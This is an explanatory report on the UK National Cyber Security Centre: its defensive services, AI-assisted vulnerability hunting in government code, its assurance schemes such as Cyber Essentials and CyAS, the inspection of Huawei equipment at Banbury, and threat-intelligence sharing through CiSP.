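The NCSC began with the public sector largely because another government body could give orders there. The Government Digital Service, which set the rules for official websites, required services on its main domain to adopt the strictest DMARC setting from October 2016. The NCSC supplied the expertise and relied on that body's authority. Levy also wanted to test measures on government first, since a bank would be more willing to adopt one that departments had already used without serious trouble. It would also have been harder for an intelligence agency to justify offering to handle private citizens' internet lookups.

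Private firms got some of the benefit without joining anything. Takedown covered sites hosted in Britain whatever brand they imitated, and because DMARC is an open standard, any company can adopt it. Protective DNS stayed mainly with public bodies, though the NCSC later extended it to schools. Share and Defend gives internet providers lists of malicious sites to block for their customers. This is the closest the programme has come to the national filtering its founders had in mind, and it depends on the providers agreeing to take part.

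In 2024 the NCSC announced a new version of the programme. The agency would build services only where the market couldn't, or where being part of GCHQ gave it a real advantage, and it would try to pass successful new ones to other owners within three years. It had already closed Logging Made Easy, a free tool for recording network activity, which the American cyber agency CISA took over. The NCSC closed Web Check and Mail Check at the end of March 2026 and pointed users towards commercial products. Protective DNS continues, and Accenture and Cloudflare took over running it from Nominet, its original operator, in 2024.

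Government engineers are scarce, so it makes sense for them not to compete with companies that sell the same thing, but this leaves small public bodies worse off. A council that ignored problems with its website until a free service reported them may not buy a replacement for that service.

### AI looks for flaws in government software

The newest work uses AI to look for faults, much as Web Check did, but in much greater depth. Web Check examined websites from outside for known faults, whereas a capable AI model can read the underlying code and find mistakes nobody has noticed.

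The AI Security Institute had been testing models on hacking tasks, but the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI leaves the lab* points out that a good score in an artificial test doesn't prove a model can find and fix flaws in real software. To test that, the coordination centre, a joint initiative of the NCSC and the former technology department, ran weekly sessions in which government teams used the latest models to scan code that departments had already published. The organisers gave the teams access to the models, let them build their own tools and kept whatever worked. By June 2026 the teams had found more than 400 flaws across nine departments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. The centre concluded that finding a flaw is not the same as fixing it, and planned to move on to software whose code is not public.

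Officials call the wider effort Project DROMOS. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) put the total from two pilots at over a thousand "potential" vulnerabilities in October. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) gives the fullest count, with 1,352 findings in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. One flaw could have let an outsider run malicious code on a government digital service that officials have not named. The government says it has fixed all the critical flaws and has no evidence that anyone had exploited the findings.

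The accounts differ on what the AI examined. Chapman describes a search of stored code. Alexander Martin reports that DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and then moved into "live government environments", where it found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. A flaw in stored code may be harmless because nobody uses that part of the program or because another defence blocks an attack. Testing a running system shows more about whether an attacker could get in, but it can also disrupt the service. The published total of 1,352 seems to come from the search of stored code, so it does not show how many ways an attacker could get into working systems.

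The government has not broken the total down by severity or department. It has also not said how many of the flaws ordinary scanning tools would have caught, or how many hours people spent checking the AI's findings and making repairs. DROMOS has found serious flaws that departments had missed, and departments have repaired the worst, but how much safer they are as a result is still unknown. The Government Cyber Unit, which led the pilots, has another £24 million to extend the work.

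### What is still a plan

Two larger projects had been funded but had produced no results by early December 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, or NERV Centre, and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield.

The NERV Centre would use AI to look for flaws across critical national infrastructure and the wider economy, building on some of the NCSC's existing projects. Departments fixed what DROMOS found partly because government was searching its own code, but a private company can ignore a warning from the NERV Centre, just as it can ignore the "10 Steps". It may also be receiving many warnings. Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the volunteers and companies behind Linux, a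 widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. If fixing flaws already takes longer than finding them, finding more will help only if somebody decides which to fix first.

Cyber Shield is closer to Protective DNS, because it is meant to act without waiting for a person to read a report. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a programme for "agentic detection, analysis and response" using AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. According to Alexander Martin, the NCSC would provide the platform and information about threats, while security companies and open-source developers would build agents to run inside organisations around the country. The £60 million covers a first phase focused on detecting and blocking attacks, and includes £25 million for a fund that British AI and security companies can compete for.

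Stan (2026) notes in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the Treasury's announcement gives no date for deploying the agents and no rule on how far they may act without human approval. The missing rule is the more serious omission, because an agent that wrongly disconnects a computer at a water treatment works could interrupt the water supply, whereas Protective DNS only inconveniences an office worker when it blocks a harmless website by mistake. The government intends to look into a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where companies could try such tools under a regulator's supervision. The owner of the treatment works would still have to agree to the agent's use there.

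## How do its assurance schemes work?

In security, "assurance" means evidence that an organisation, service or product is as secure as claimed. The NCSC writes the standard, and the applicant pays for the checking, which private companies usually do. The NCSC can only recommend that firms meet the standard, but their customers can insist on it. If a government department buys only from firms that hold a particular security certificate, firms that want its business will get the certificate even though no law requires it.

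The NCSC has separate schemes for organisations, security services and products because a certificate covers only what someone has examined. A software company can keep its office computers secure and still sell a program full of flaws.

| What the scheme covers | Example | Who checks | What a buyer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation | Cyber Essentials | A licensed certification body | The organisation had basic protections in place when it applied |
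| A service provider | Cyber Incident Response | The NCSC, or a partner acting for it | The firm has competent people and sound methods |
| A product | Cyber Resilience Test Facilities | An approved laboratory | Independent testers have examined the maker's security claims |

### Five basic controls

Cyber Essentials began in June 2014, two years before the NCSC, which now owns it. It asks for five things:

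- Firewalls that block connections from the internet the organisation doesn't need.
- Secure configuration, which means removing default passwords and unused accounts and software.
- Security updates, with fixes for serious flaws installed within 14 days.
- User access control, so that staff can reach only what their jobs require and need more than a password for cloud services.
- Malware protection, through scanning software or a list of approved programs.

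For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a senior person signs it, and an assessor marks the answers without inspecting any computers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* brochure, the company IASME has been the only delivery partner since 2020, when it replaced five. IASME licenses the certification bodies, and NCSC (2022) counted more than 300 of them.

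Applicants choose and pay their own certification body, so a strict assessor risks losing customers to a lenient one. A shared set of questions and the threat of losing a licence limit the problem. But the government's quarterly figures count only the certificates awarded, so they don't show how often assessors refuse applications.

Critics have also called the scheme a box-ticking exercise, and the rules that took effect in April 2026 suggest the criticism had some merit. DigitalXRAID's *Cyber Essentials 2026 update* explains that organisations seeking Plus can no longer update only the devices that the assessor tests, or change their questionnaire answers once testing has begun. They can't leave cloud services out of the assessment either, and a director must promise to keep the controls in place all year. These changes make Plus harder to game, but at the basic level the assessor still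 has to rely mostly on the applicant's own answers.

### Who asks for it, and who has it

The government soon made Cyber Essentials a condition of some contracts involving sensitive or personal information. The Ministry of Defence's director of cyber defence, Eleanor Fairford, has since asked all industry partners to reach the lowest level of a defence certificate by the end of 2026, according to the ministry's *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026). That level includes Cyber Essentials for the business-critical systems the certificate covers.

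CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) reproduces the reasons applicants give for seeking the basic certificate. In the year to June 2026, about 12% of certificates followed a requirement in a commercial contract and 11% a requirement in a government contract. Private buyers therefore seem to have adopted a standard that government first imposed on its own suppliers, though some of the commercial contracts may be subcontracts on public work. Another 40% of applicants wanted to give customers confidence, which may mean that customers had suggested certification without requiring it.

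*Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) cites government figures in which the number of organisations that certified because a customer asked fell to zero in 2024. This is probably because the form stopped offering that answer, as CyberSmart suggests, rather than because nobody certified for that reason.

The official total for the year, 61,430 certificates, also needs correcting. It adds 15,185 Plus certificates to 46,245 basic ones, which counts Plus holders twice because they must first get the basic certificate. CyberSmart therefore compares only the 46,245 basic certificates with the number of private businesses that have employees.

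| Employees | Certificates, year to June 2026 | As a share of UK businesses that size |
|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 52% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 24% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 7.4% |
| Under 10 | 16,555 | 1.4% |

Overall, that is 3.3% of businesses with employees, and less than 1% of all 5.5 million private businesses, most of which are one person working alone. The true shares are probably lower, because an organisation can hold several certificates and the count seems to include public bodies and charities, which are not in the business total. CyberSmart sells certification and has signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge, so it has an interest in the scheme's growth, but its method is clear and it points out most of these limits.

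The number of Cyber Essentials certificates rose by about 20% in a year, and roughly 85% of holders renew. Reaching new firms is harder, as only 12% of businesses had heard of the scheme, according to ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* (2026). In November the government cut the price for small and medium-sized firms by 75%, to between £80 and £125 plus VAT, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). The more than 230 businesses that have signed the pledge can refer groups of smaller suppliers for free certification. These referrals may work better than the discount, because a supplier has more reason to listen to a large customer than to an advertising campaign.

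### The 92% figure

Ministers often say that organisations with Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said this meant the government could "now prove" that the scheme improved security. Two years earlier, the NCSC had put the figure at 60% for small and medium-sized firms. Ministers quote the newer figure without saying how many policies it covers or whether the insurers compared firms of similar size in similar trades.

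Safer firms may be more likely to certify. A firm that already installs updates on time has little to do before it passes, while one with ten-year-old servers faces a large bill. The government's latest impact evaluation, which DSIT published in October 2024, offers some support for this. Pye Tait Consulting polled 606 people for it, and Computer Weekly reports that certified organisations rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for those that had never certified. DSIT thought the scheme had made its users more aware of the risk. It is just as plausible that managers who were already worried chose to apply, and the survey can't show which came first.

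The insurance may also distort the comparison. Smaller British organisations that certify everything they run can get a basic cyber policy with the certificate. They may forget to claim on a policy they never set out to buy, whereas firms that looked for one may have expected trouble. If the insurers' data include the free policies, certified firms would look safer than they are.

Incident records would be better evidence, but the government hasn't connected them to the scheme. Kanishka Narayan, then a technology minister, told Parliament in December 2025 that officials knew which organisations held certificates but not whether they had reported an incident in the past year (Parallel Parliament (2025)). In the same answer, Narayan cited the 92% figure as grounds for confidence.

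The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes a large wealth management company that asked more than 2,800 independent partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and incidents fell by around 80%. Self-selection matters less here because the company made the request. But the NCSC picked the case to promote the scheme, there was no comparison group, and Cyber Essentials Plus is the audited certificate, which only a third of holders have. The five controls close the gaps that many common attacks use, so they very probably prevent some of those attacks. The 92% figure is still a poor guide to what would happen if a reluctant firm certified.

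### Testers and responders for hire

The NCSC's Cyber Incident Response (CIR) scheme publishes a list of firms that meet its standard, so that a company under attack can spend less time comparing security consultants. The scheme's enhanced level is for firms that can handle attacks by capable adversaries, including foreign states. The NCSC's *CIR Enhanced Standard* requires each member firm to have one person responsible for the technical work and another for the service as a whole, so a customer knows whom to hold to account.

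CHECK, which the NCSC inherited from CESG, covers penetration testing. Specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission and report the flaws they find. Public bodies use CHECK firms to test their networks. The quality of a test depends heavily on the tester, so the NCSC looks at individuals as well as companies. The Cyber Scheme, for example, runs an NCSC-recognised exam for team leaders, with separate versions for networks and web applications.

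The NCSC sometimes has other organisations vet the firms. When it opened a scheme for companies that run practice incidents, it had IASME and CREST, an industry body for security testers, assess the applicants (IASME's *New NCSC Cyber Incident Exercising scheme opens for business* (2023)). This frees NCSC staff for other work, but it also means that a certificate with the NCSC's name on it may depend on the judgement of an organisation that earns money from the scheme.

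### From checklists to principles

CESG used to assess many security products against a fixed list of features for each type. This gave buyers a simple answer, but a new kind of product might not fit any of the lists. A product could also pass and then receive updates that nobody had examined.

In a 2021 white paper the NCSC chose another method, principles-based assurance. The Quantum Communications Hub's *Technology Assurance Principles Documentation* says that assessors look at how the maker develops the product, how well the design resists attack, and how the maker will keep it secure throughout its life. They also consider where people will use the product. For example, according to the law firm Weightmans, a home router has to meet a different standard from one meant for a bank.

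The maker first uses the NCSC's published principles to write security claims about its product. It takes these claims to an approved laboratory, a Cyber Resilience Test Facility, which examines the evidence. According to the NCSC's *PBA Infographic*, the maker then receives a certificate confirming that an approved facility has carried out a recognised assessment, and can show it to customers along with the claims and a statement of the risks. For lower-risk uses, the maker can assess itself.

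This suits a security team that knows what it needs. A hospital's purchasing office may find the old pass-or-fail result easier to use, because two routers can both have certificates even though their makers have claimed different things. The laboratories' standard test also assumes attackers with widely available tools. Britain set up a separate, much deeper inspection for equipment from Huawei, a supplier that officials worried the Chinese state could influence. Capacity is also limited, with only four certified laboratories according to Infinum's *We Became One of Only Four NCSC-Certified Cyber Resilience Test Facilities*.

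### Simulated attackers

The NCSC's newest scheme, Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS), opened on 11 November 2026. Commercial testers act like a criminal group or hostile state, and the client learns whether its staff notice and how they respond. A penetration test might find a weak password on a server, while a CyAS team would use that password to move towards something important, such as the controls of a power station, and see whether anyone stopped it.

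The clients are mainly government bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, and they choose a tester from the NCSC's list. Chapman (2026), in *NCSC launches new CyAS scheme to bolster UK cyber resilience*, describes how testers first study the client's technology and likely attackers, then plan an attack based on both. They can start outside the network, or inside it on the assumption that an attacker has already got in. SC Media UK's *NCSC launches guidance for cyber adversary simulation scheme* reports that the NCSC recommends starting inside for organisations whose security is already mature. An organisation without good monitoring would learn little from either approach beyond its need for better monitoring.

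The NCSC created its adversary simulation scheme because the quality of such services "can vary significantly", according to its *Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS)*. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Adversary Simulation Scheme Standards* (2026) lists four documents that providers must follow, covering the company, its technical methods, its reports and the competence of its individual testers. Senior managers must formally commit the company, which can subcontract only to other scheme members. The NCSC is currently running a pilot to measure demand and refine the method.

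CyAS joins several existing schemes. A power company may already need Cyber Essentials for its contracts, hire a CHECK firm to test its systems, and pay for a Cyber Resilience Audit, in which an assured provider judges it against the Cyber Assessment Framework. These schemes test different things, since an audit can confirm that a company has an alarm system without showing whether anyone responds to it. But the same engineers have to prepare for every visit, which takes time from repairs. Andrew Costis of AttackIQ, which sells attack-simulation software, says in *NCSC Launches Cyber Adversary Testing to Help Build Resilience* (Muncaster, 2026) that teams must repeat an attack after fixing a weakness to check that the fix worked. This is sound advice, but it makes testing more expensive.

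CyAS clients pay their testers, as Cyber Essentials applicants pay their assessors. The conflict of interest is milder in CyAS because a company that hires people to break into its systems usually wants to know how they did it. It would become more serious if regulators, who helped design the scheme, began to rely on the reports, because clients would then have a reason to prefer testers who found less.

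## What did inspecting Huawei's equipment show about the limits of assurance?

From 2010, Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, paid for a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where vetted British inspectors examined the company's source code (the form of a program that people write and can read). The board overseeing the laboratory published its findings in unusual detail, so outsiders can see how much a state learned by inspecting a supplier it did not fully trust.

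### Huawei pays for its own inspectors

In 2003 BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, told officials that Huawei was interested in supplying part of a £10 billion upgrade. BT signed a contract two years later, but officials did not tell ministers about the security question until 2006. Officials knew of a legal power to intervene but thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences of using it would be too serious, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The committee was shocked that nobody had consulted ministers.

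As more operators bought from Huawei, the government persuaded the company to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC). Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, while GCHQ arranged for the staff to get the same security clearance as intelligence officers. Its director had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. Operators didn't have to use the centre, and in 2013 only three of the five with Huawei equipment did. Huawei did not begin to release all the types of code that the inspectors needed until March 2012.

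Members of the committee had assumed, until they asked, that GCHQ ran the centre. Huawei employed the staff, which the committee called "self-policing", and it recommended that GCHQ employ them instead. GCHQ answered that Huawei employees could see the company's internal database of faults and had more influence over its engineers than an outside contractor would. The committee replied that Huawei's commercial reasons for keeping information from other companies did not apply to GCHQ.

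Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, sided with GCHQ in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He argued that Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would complicate access for anyone Huawei did not employ, and that taxpayers might face liabilities if GCHQ came between Huawei and its customers. But he largely accepted the committee's minimum safeguards. GCHQ would take the lead in choosing senior staff, and a board chaired by GCHQ would oversee the centre and report every year.

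Ciaran Martin chaired the board from 2014 and kept the role when he moved to the NCSC. A Huawei executive was his deputy, but GCHQ had the final say in any disagreement. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, hiring or reports. They found only minor problems. In 2019, for instance, Huawei received three reports on low-impact flaws before the NCSC or the operators did, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). The auditors did not assess the quality of the technical work or whether the arrangement was sensible. They could show that Huawei was not interfering with its inspectors, but that was only part of the committee's concern.

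### What the inspectors did

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) describes two main kinds of test. In a product evaluation, inspectors generally tested equipment by itself. In a solution evaluation, they tested it as part of an operator's network, where a flaw may matter less because other defences protect the equipment, or more because it gives access to something important.

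The NCSC wanted the inspectors to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and on average they did. They reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw threatened the whole country, they could withhold the details from Huawei until British operators had dealt with the danger. They did this in 2019.

The centre completed five product evaluations in 2014 and 42 in 2019, and had 39 staff at the end of 2019. Hiring more was difficult. Between April and December 2015 it received 359 applications, but only nine people accepted jobs and one of them withdrew before starting, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016). The vetting rules alone excluded 67 candidates. The inspectors therefore depended on software tools to scan the code, but GCHQ had told the Intelligence and Security Committee in 2008 that nobody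 could go through more than a million lines and be "absolutely confident you have found everything".

### Does the inspected code match the product?

Telephone networks run binaries, files of instructions that machines can follow but people can hardly read. Engineers produce them by translating source code with a program called a compiler. The inspectors in Banbury examined source code, but the operators installed binaries that Huawei had built in China.

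Suppose one source file checks passwords, and the version sent to Banbury locks an account after five wrong guesses. An older version with no limit is still on the computer in China that builds the product, and it gets compiled into the product by mistake. The inspectors find nothing wrong and write an accurate report, but about code that isn't in the product. An attacker can keep guessing passwords without being locked out. A dishonest supplier could cause the same mismatch on purpose.

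To rule this out, inspectors can build the product themselves from the code they have read and compare the result with the supplier's binary, a test called binary equivalence. The two files don't have to be identical, since some build tools produce slightly different output each time, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference. A match shows that they inspected the code used to build the supplier's binary, though that code may still be insecure.

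The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the complete code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017, by which time the inspectors had been working on partial code for about seven years.

They then found that Huawei's engineers could not reliably repeat their own builds. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier jobs, as in the password example, and supposedly identical versions of some components differed significantly. By mid-2018 the centre could reproduce one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it didn't fit the rest of its network. The inspectors had verified eight builds by the end of 2019, but Huawei was still doing this work as a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted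 it would last.

### Three reassuring reports, then a warning

In 2015 and 2016 the board told the National Security Adviser that the centre had met its obligations to provide assurance that any risks from Huawei had been "sufficiently mitigated". The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) repeated this, although the board's members knew by then about the missing code and the failed builds. They may have been able to repeat it because the wording was about the centre's work. The board's main job was to judge whether the centre was competent and independent, and it was. A minister reading quickly could easily have taken the statement as a judgement on the equipment.

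The HCSEC Oversight Board's conclusion changed in July 2018, when its *Annual Report 2018* (2018) gave "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. The board could not trace the inspected code to the products in use. The NCSC had also discovered that Huawei products containing another company's security-critical software would stay in service after that software lost its normal support in 2020. The software was an old operating system in which all programs shared one area of memory, so a flaw in any of them could expose the rest.

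The board had learned how much the earlier inspections had left uncertain, and it now said so in its main conclusion. It had not found that British networks had suddenly become more dangerous.

### Seventy copies of the same software

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) contains the most striking evidence. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called it the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei by any national government so far. All the board's members, including those from Huawei, agreed the text.

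The inspectors compared two versions of Huawei's software for a 4G base station, which connects mobile phones to the network. Both versions used OpenSSL, a free software library that helps to encrypt connections. A well-run product would normally need one current copy. The earlier version had 70 full copies, drawn from four releases, and 304 partial ones. Huawei cut these to six full and 17 partial copies in the later version, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

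They also studied how the base station copied data and text in memory. Older copying functions don't check whether the data fits, so an attacker who sends too much may be able to overwrite other parts of the program. Huawei had told its developers to use safer functions, but on one circuit board that handled outside connections, about 1,200 direct calls to copying functions, roughly one in eight, still used unsafe ones.

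In some places, developers had written an instruction that replaced a safe function with an unsafe one during the build, so someone reading the rest of the code would see only the safe name. The board thought some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice", which suggests they were trying to satisfy a rule without doing the work it required.

Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering. The NCSC said this was still only a proposed budget for unspecified work. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) shows that over the next two years Huawei repaired particular faults but gave little sign of wider change.

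| Problem | End of 2018 | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the code to the product | One build matched, which no operator could use | Eight builds matched by the end of 2019 |
| Old operating system | No credible plan to replace it | By the end of 2020, 52% of affected circuit boards updated or replaced |
| General quality of the software | "Serious and systematic defects" | No overall improvement during 2020 |

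Another 23% of the affected circuit boards reached the end of their supported life in 2020, which reduced the number Huawei had to repair but did not make the boards safer. In 2019 the inspectors found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks. Huawei corrected them on time, but while doing so its engineers added a command that could switch off the product's backup defences. Huawei had fixed the resulting flaws by the end of 2020.

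### Bad engineering, not sabotage

The NCSC said in 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It blamed poor engineering. The evidence fits that explanation, since Huawei's software contained 70 copies of OpenSSL, which a government would be unlikely to need for secret access to British networks.

Guo Ping, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the 2019 report showed that the company's equipment had no backdoors, meaning hidden means of access that a manufacturer leaves on purpose (Huawei (2019)). But the NCSC had judged only the defects the inspectors had found. The inspectors could not rule out a backdoor in binaries they were unable to match to the source code.

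Whether a flaw is accidental or deliberate also matters less to a network's defenders than to diplomats, because a foreign intelligence service can use an accidental flaw as easily as one it planted. The NCSC warned that a range of attackers could exploit the flaws in Huawei's equipment. Operators had other defences that made this harder, and the NCSC knew of no case in Britain where anyone had exploited the flaws described in the 2020 report.

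### From a cap to a ban

In April 2019, Martin described the NCSC's role as "helping the government manage the strategic challenges of Chinese technology" (Martin (2019)). On 28 January 2020, ministers allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the outer parts of 5G networks, such as base stations, but excluded it from the core, which directs traffic and holds the most sensitive functions. Operators that used Huawei also had to follow a plan the NCSC had designed, which included continued inspection at Banbury.

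In May the United States tightened its sanctions by requiring chipmakers anywhere in the world to get an American licence before using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei would have to find other parts, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about some products. The problem had begun in late 2019, when the inspectors started examining equipment from which Huawei had removed American components. They expected this hardware to take more work, which might limit how many products they could check.

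The sanctions also covered the centre because it belonged to Huawei UK, and this sometimes delayed its purchase of testing tools. Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a separate company in November 2020.

On 14 July ministers told operators to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December (IT World Canada) and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the Digital Secretary, told MPs that the year's decisions would delay 5G by two to three years in total and cost up to £2 billion.

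The NCSC's new advice was a real reason for the change, but ministers had others. Washington had been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, and in March 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over the January decision. The sanctions let ministers reverse their policy without saying the NCSC's earlier judgement had been wrong. The board that oversaw the centre had no input into the decisions.

At first ministers could only advise operators, but the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave them power to enforce the policy. They issued legal directions to 35 companies in October 2022. BT missed the end-of-2023 deadline for removing Huawei equipment from its core network, although it had moved nearly all its traffic off that equipment by then. In December 2026 operators had about a year left to remove Huawei from their 5G networks. The directions allow some Huawei equipment to stay in full-fibre broadband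 networks, so Britain will still have a reason to inspect it after 2027.

### A well-understood supplier

In its 2019 statement, Huawei quoted Martin calling Britain's regime for the company "arguably the toughest and most rigorous" in the world. Both had an interest in saying so, but the public record supports the claim. No other Western government had published anything comparable to the board's technical findings. Operators received several hundred warnings about particular flaws in 2018, and more the following year. The NCSC said it could offer even limited assurance only because the evaluation centre had given Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects.

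The reports are less useful for choosing between suppliers. The Cabinet Office had hoped in 2011 that the centre would make Huawei about as safe to use as other established manufacturers. Huawei's software was poor by the standard the board used, which was good industry practice. But the board did not publish similar inspections of Huawei's main rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, so the reports cannot show how much better an operator would have done with another supplier.

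The centre also had little power over the people who needed to act on its findings. GCHQ first demanded better control of Huawei's code and build tools in 2010. Huawei rejected a report by the inspectors on the same subject in 2016, and two years later the inspectors found the problems throughout its product lines. One operator installed a text-message system despite problems the inspectors had found. It expected to upgrade the system later, but had not done so when the board reported in 2018. The NCSC's strongest sanction was probably publicity. It could tell Huawei how to repair a particular product, as it did once in 2019, but it did not think it could run the company's engineering that way for long.

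More inspectors would have helped only up to a point. In 2019 Huawei supplied five versions of the same 5G base station to four British operators, and the centre had to analyse each one. The NCSC had no evidence that customers abroad used the same versions, so it couldn't rely on foreign inspections.

Even a perfect inspection could not have settled the main political question, which was whether Britain should depend on a company subject to Chinese law. That law requires companies to work with the country's intelligence agencies, and IT World Canada noted that the board did not deal with the pressure this might put on Huawei. Checking the software a company supplies today cannot show what its government may ask it to put in next year's update. The NCSC's July 2020 advice didn't settle the question either, because the advice was based on whether inspectors could still check the equipment properly.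 If Washington had lifted its sanctions, the technical case for the ban would have weakened, but ministers would still have had to decide whether to depend on Huawei.

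## What do companies and the NCSC give each other?

Huawei let British inspectors read its code because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. Most companies that tell the NCSC about attacks on their networks have no contract at stake, and few have a legal duty to do so, but they hope to learn something useful in return.

Hannigan writes that most of what an attacker could break into lies outside government networks, so a bank or a hosting company will often see new malicious software spreading before any official does. GCHQ may know who wrote the software and whom they plan to attack next, because it spies on some attackers. The bank can't lawfully get this information by hacking into a foreign spy agency's server, and the NCSC usually relies on the bank to show it what is happening inside the bank's network.

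### From a secret report to a firewall

GCHQ says little in public about how it clears intelligence for release, but an example shows why this is difficult. Suppose GCHQ has secretly gained access to a server used by a foreign hacking group. Its analysts see the group preparing to attack British electricity companies from a new internet address. Their report is top secret because releasing it would show the group that somebody is watching the server.

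The electricity companies need the address, and perhaps a digital fingerprint of the malicious file, but they don't need to know about the server. Security staff call such traces indicators of compromise. An analyst can remove everything else from the report, but must then judge whether the indicators alone would reveal the source. They won't if a security firm has already published the address. But if only the group and GCHQ know it, 20 companies blocking it on the same afternoon would hint strongly at the source.

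GCHQ could hide the address in a longer list of addresses gathered from ordinary sources, wait until the group has used it against somebody, or warn one or two vetted people at the companies most at risk. If the intelligence came from an ally, the ally would have to agree too.

Secrecy would account for only part of the delay in blocking the address, because companies also need time to act on the warning. Somebody at each company has to read it, search old records for connections to the address, check that no legitimate service uses it, and get permission to change the firewall. A company with security staff on duty all night might need an hour, but a smaller one might need a week, and by then the group may have moved to another address.

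GCHQ has tried to speed up its part of the process. Jeremy Fleming, then its director, told the NCSC's conference in April 2019 that analysts could now share urgent secret information in seconds, with one click. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2019* (2019) reports a tenfold rise in the indicators the centre shared, to more than 1,000 a month. Automation suits routine cases, where officials have already agreed what they can release, but someone still has to decide whether a warning is worth risking a source. The monthly total doesn't show how old the indicators were when they arrived or how many companies used them.

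### Why defenders drifted away from CiSP

The Cyber Security Information Sharing Partnership (CiSP) was the main place for companies to share information about cyber threats. It opened in March 2013, when the *Financial Times* called it "a secure Facebook for Cyber Threats". Professional Security reported at the time that Francis Maude, the minister responsible, argued that businesses were by far the biggest victims of cyber crime. Stuart Murdoch, whose company Surevine built the platform, says in *UK's CiSP* (techUK, 2023) that it grew out of an industry-led scheme called Project Auburn.

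CiSP was free and voluntary. It was meant for network defenders, the people who watch an organisation's systems for intruders. A defender could describe a suspicious email and ask whether anyone else had received it. Other companies might answer, and the posts also went to a "fusion cell" where industry staff worked with GCHQ, MI5 and the National Crime Agency.

Government support made it easier for rivals to talk without seeming to collude, and Murdoch says some of what they shared was exempt from freedom of information requests. Members labelled information under the Traffic Light Protocol, which British officials had devised in the early 2000s. Red information is only for the people in the conversation, while amber can be shared with colleagues or clients who need it. Green can be shared with the wider security community, and clear (formerly white) can be shared with anyone.

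The platform grew to more than 17,000 users in over 30 sectors. Murdoch counts this as a success, but the technology trade body techUK (2024) says members' skills came to vary widely. Defenders had less reason to post details of a live break-in when many readers couldn't act on them.

CiSP had also passed from the Cabinet Office to CERT-UK and then to the NCSC, which eventually put its engagement staff in charge of it instead of its incident team. Multinational companies had trouble including colleagues abroad. Many of the most useful exchanges moved to Slack channels for the NCSC's trusted partners and to MISP, open-source software that passes indicators between computers.

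The NCSC tried to repair the platform. It found that inactive accounts had damaged trust and planned to delete them, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC plans for new version of CiSP*. After a delay, it promised a replacement built partly on Microsoft technology, according to UKAuthority's *New version of CiSP to launch in spring 2023*.

Accounts differ on what happened next. In March 2024 techUK said that the NCSC had retired CiSP, and it gathered members to discuss whether industry should own a successor. But the NI Cyber Security Centre's undated *CISP* describes a free NCSC platform that is open to members and has the same initials, which now stand for "Connect Inform Share Protect". The replacement may have opened under the new name and closed later, or techUK may have meant only the original. In November 2026 the main menu on the NCSC's website included the centre's other partnership schemes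 but not CISP, so it was at least no longer prominent.

### Smaller groups

Some members had wanted more privacy from the start. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, set up a closed area on CiSP, which it called a "safe space", where firms could discuss attacks without harming their reputations. Clients trust accountants with their financial records, so few firms would want to admit a break-in to thousands of strangers.

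People in a small group know who will read what they post, and they soon notice a member who takes information and never gives any. They often use similar software, so a warning from one is likely to matter to the rest. But gangs attack more than one industry, and a group of accountants may never warn the solicitors whom the same criminals attack a week later.

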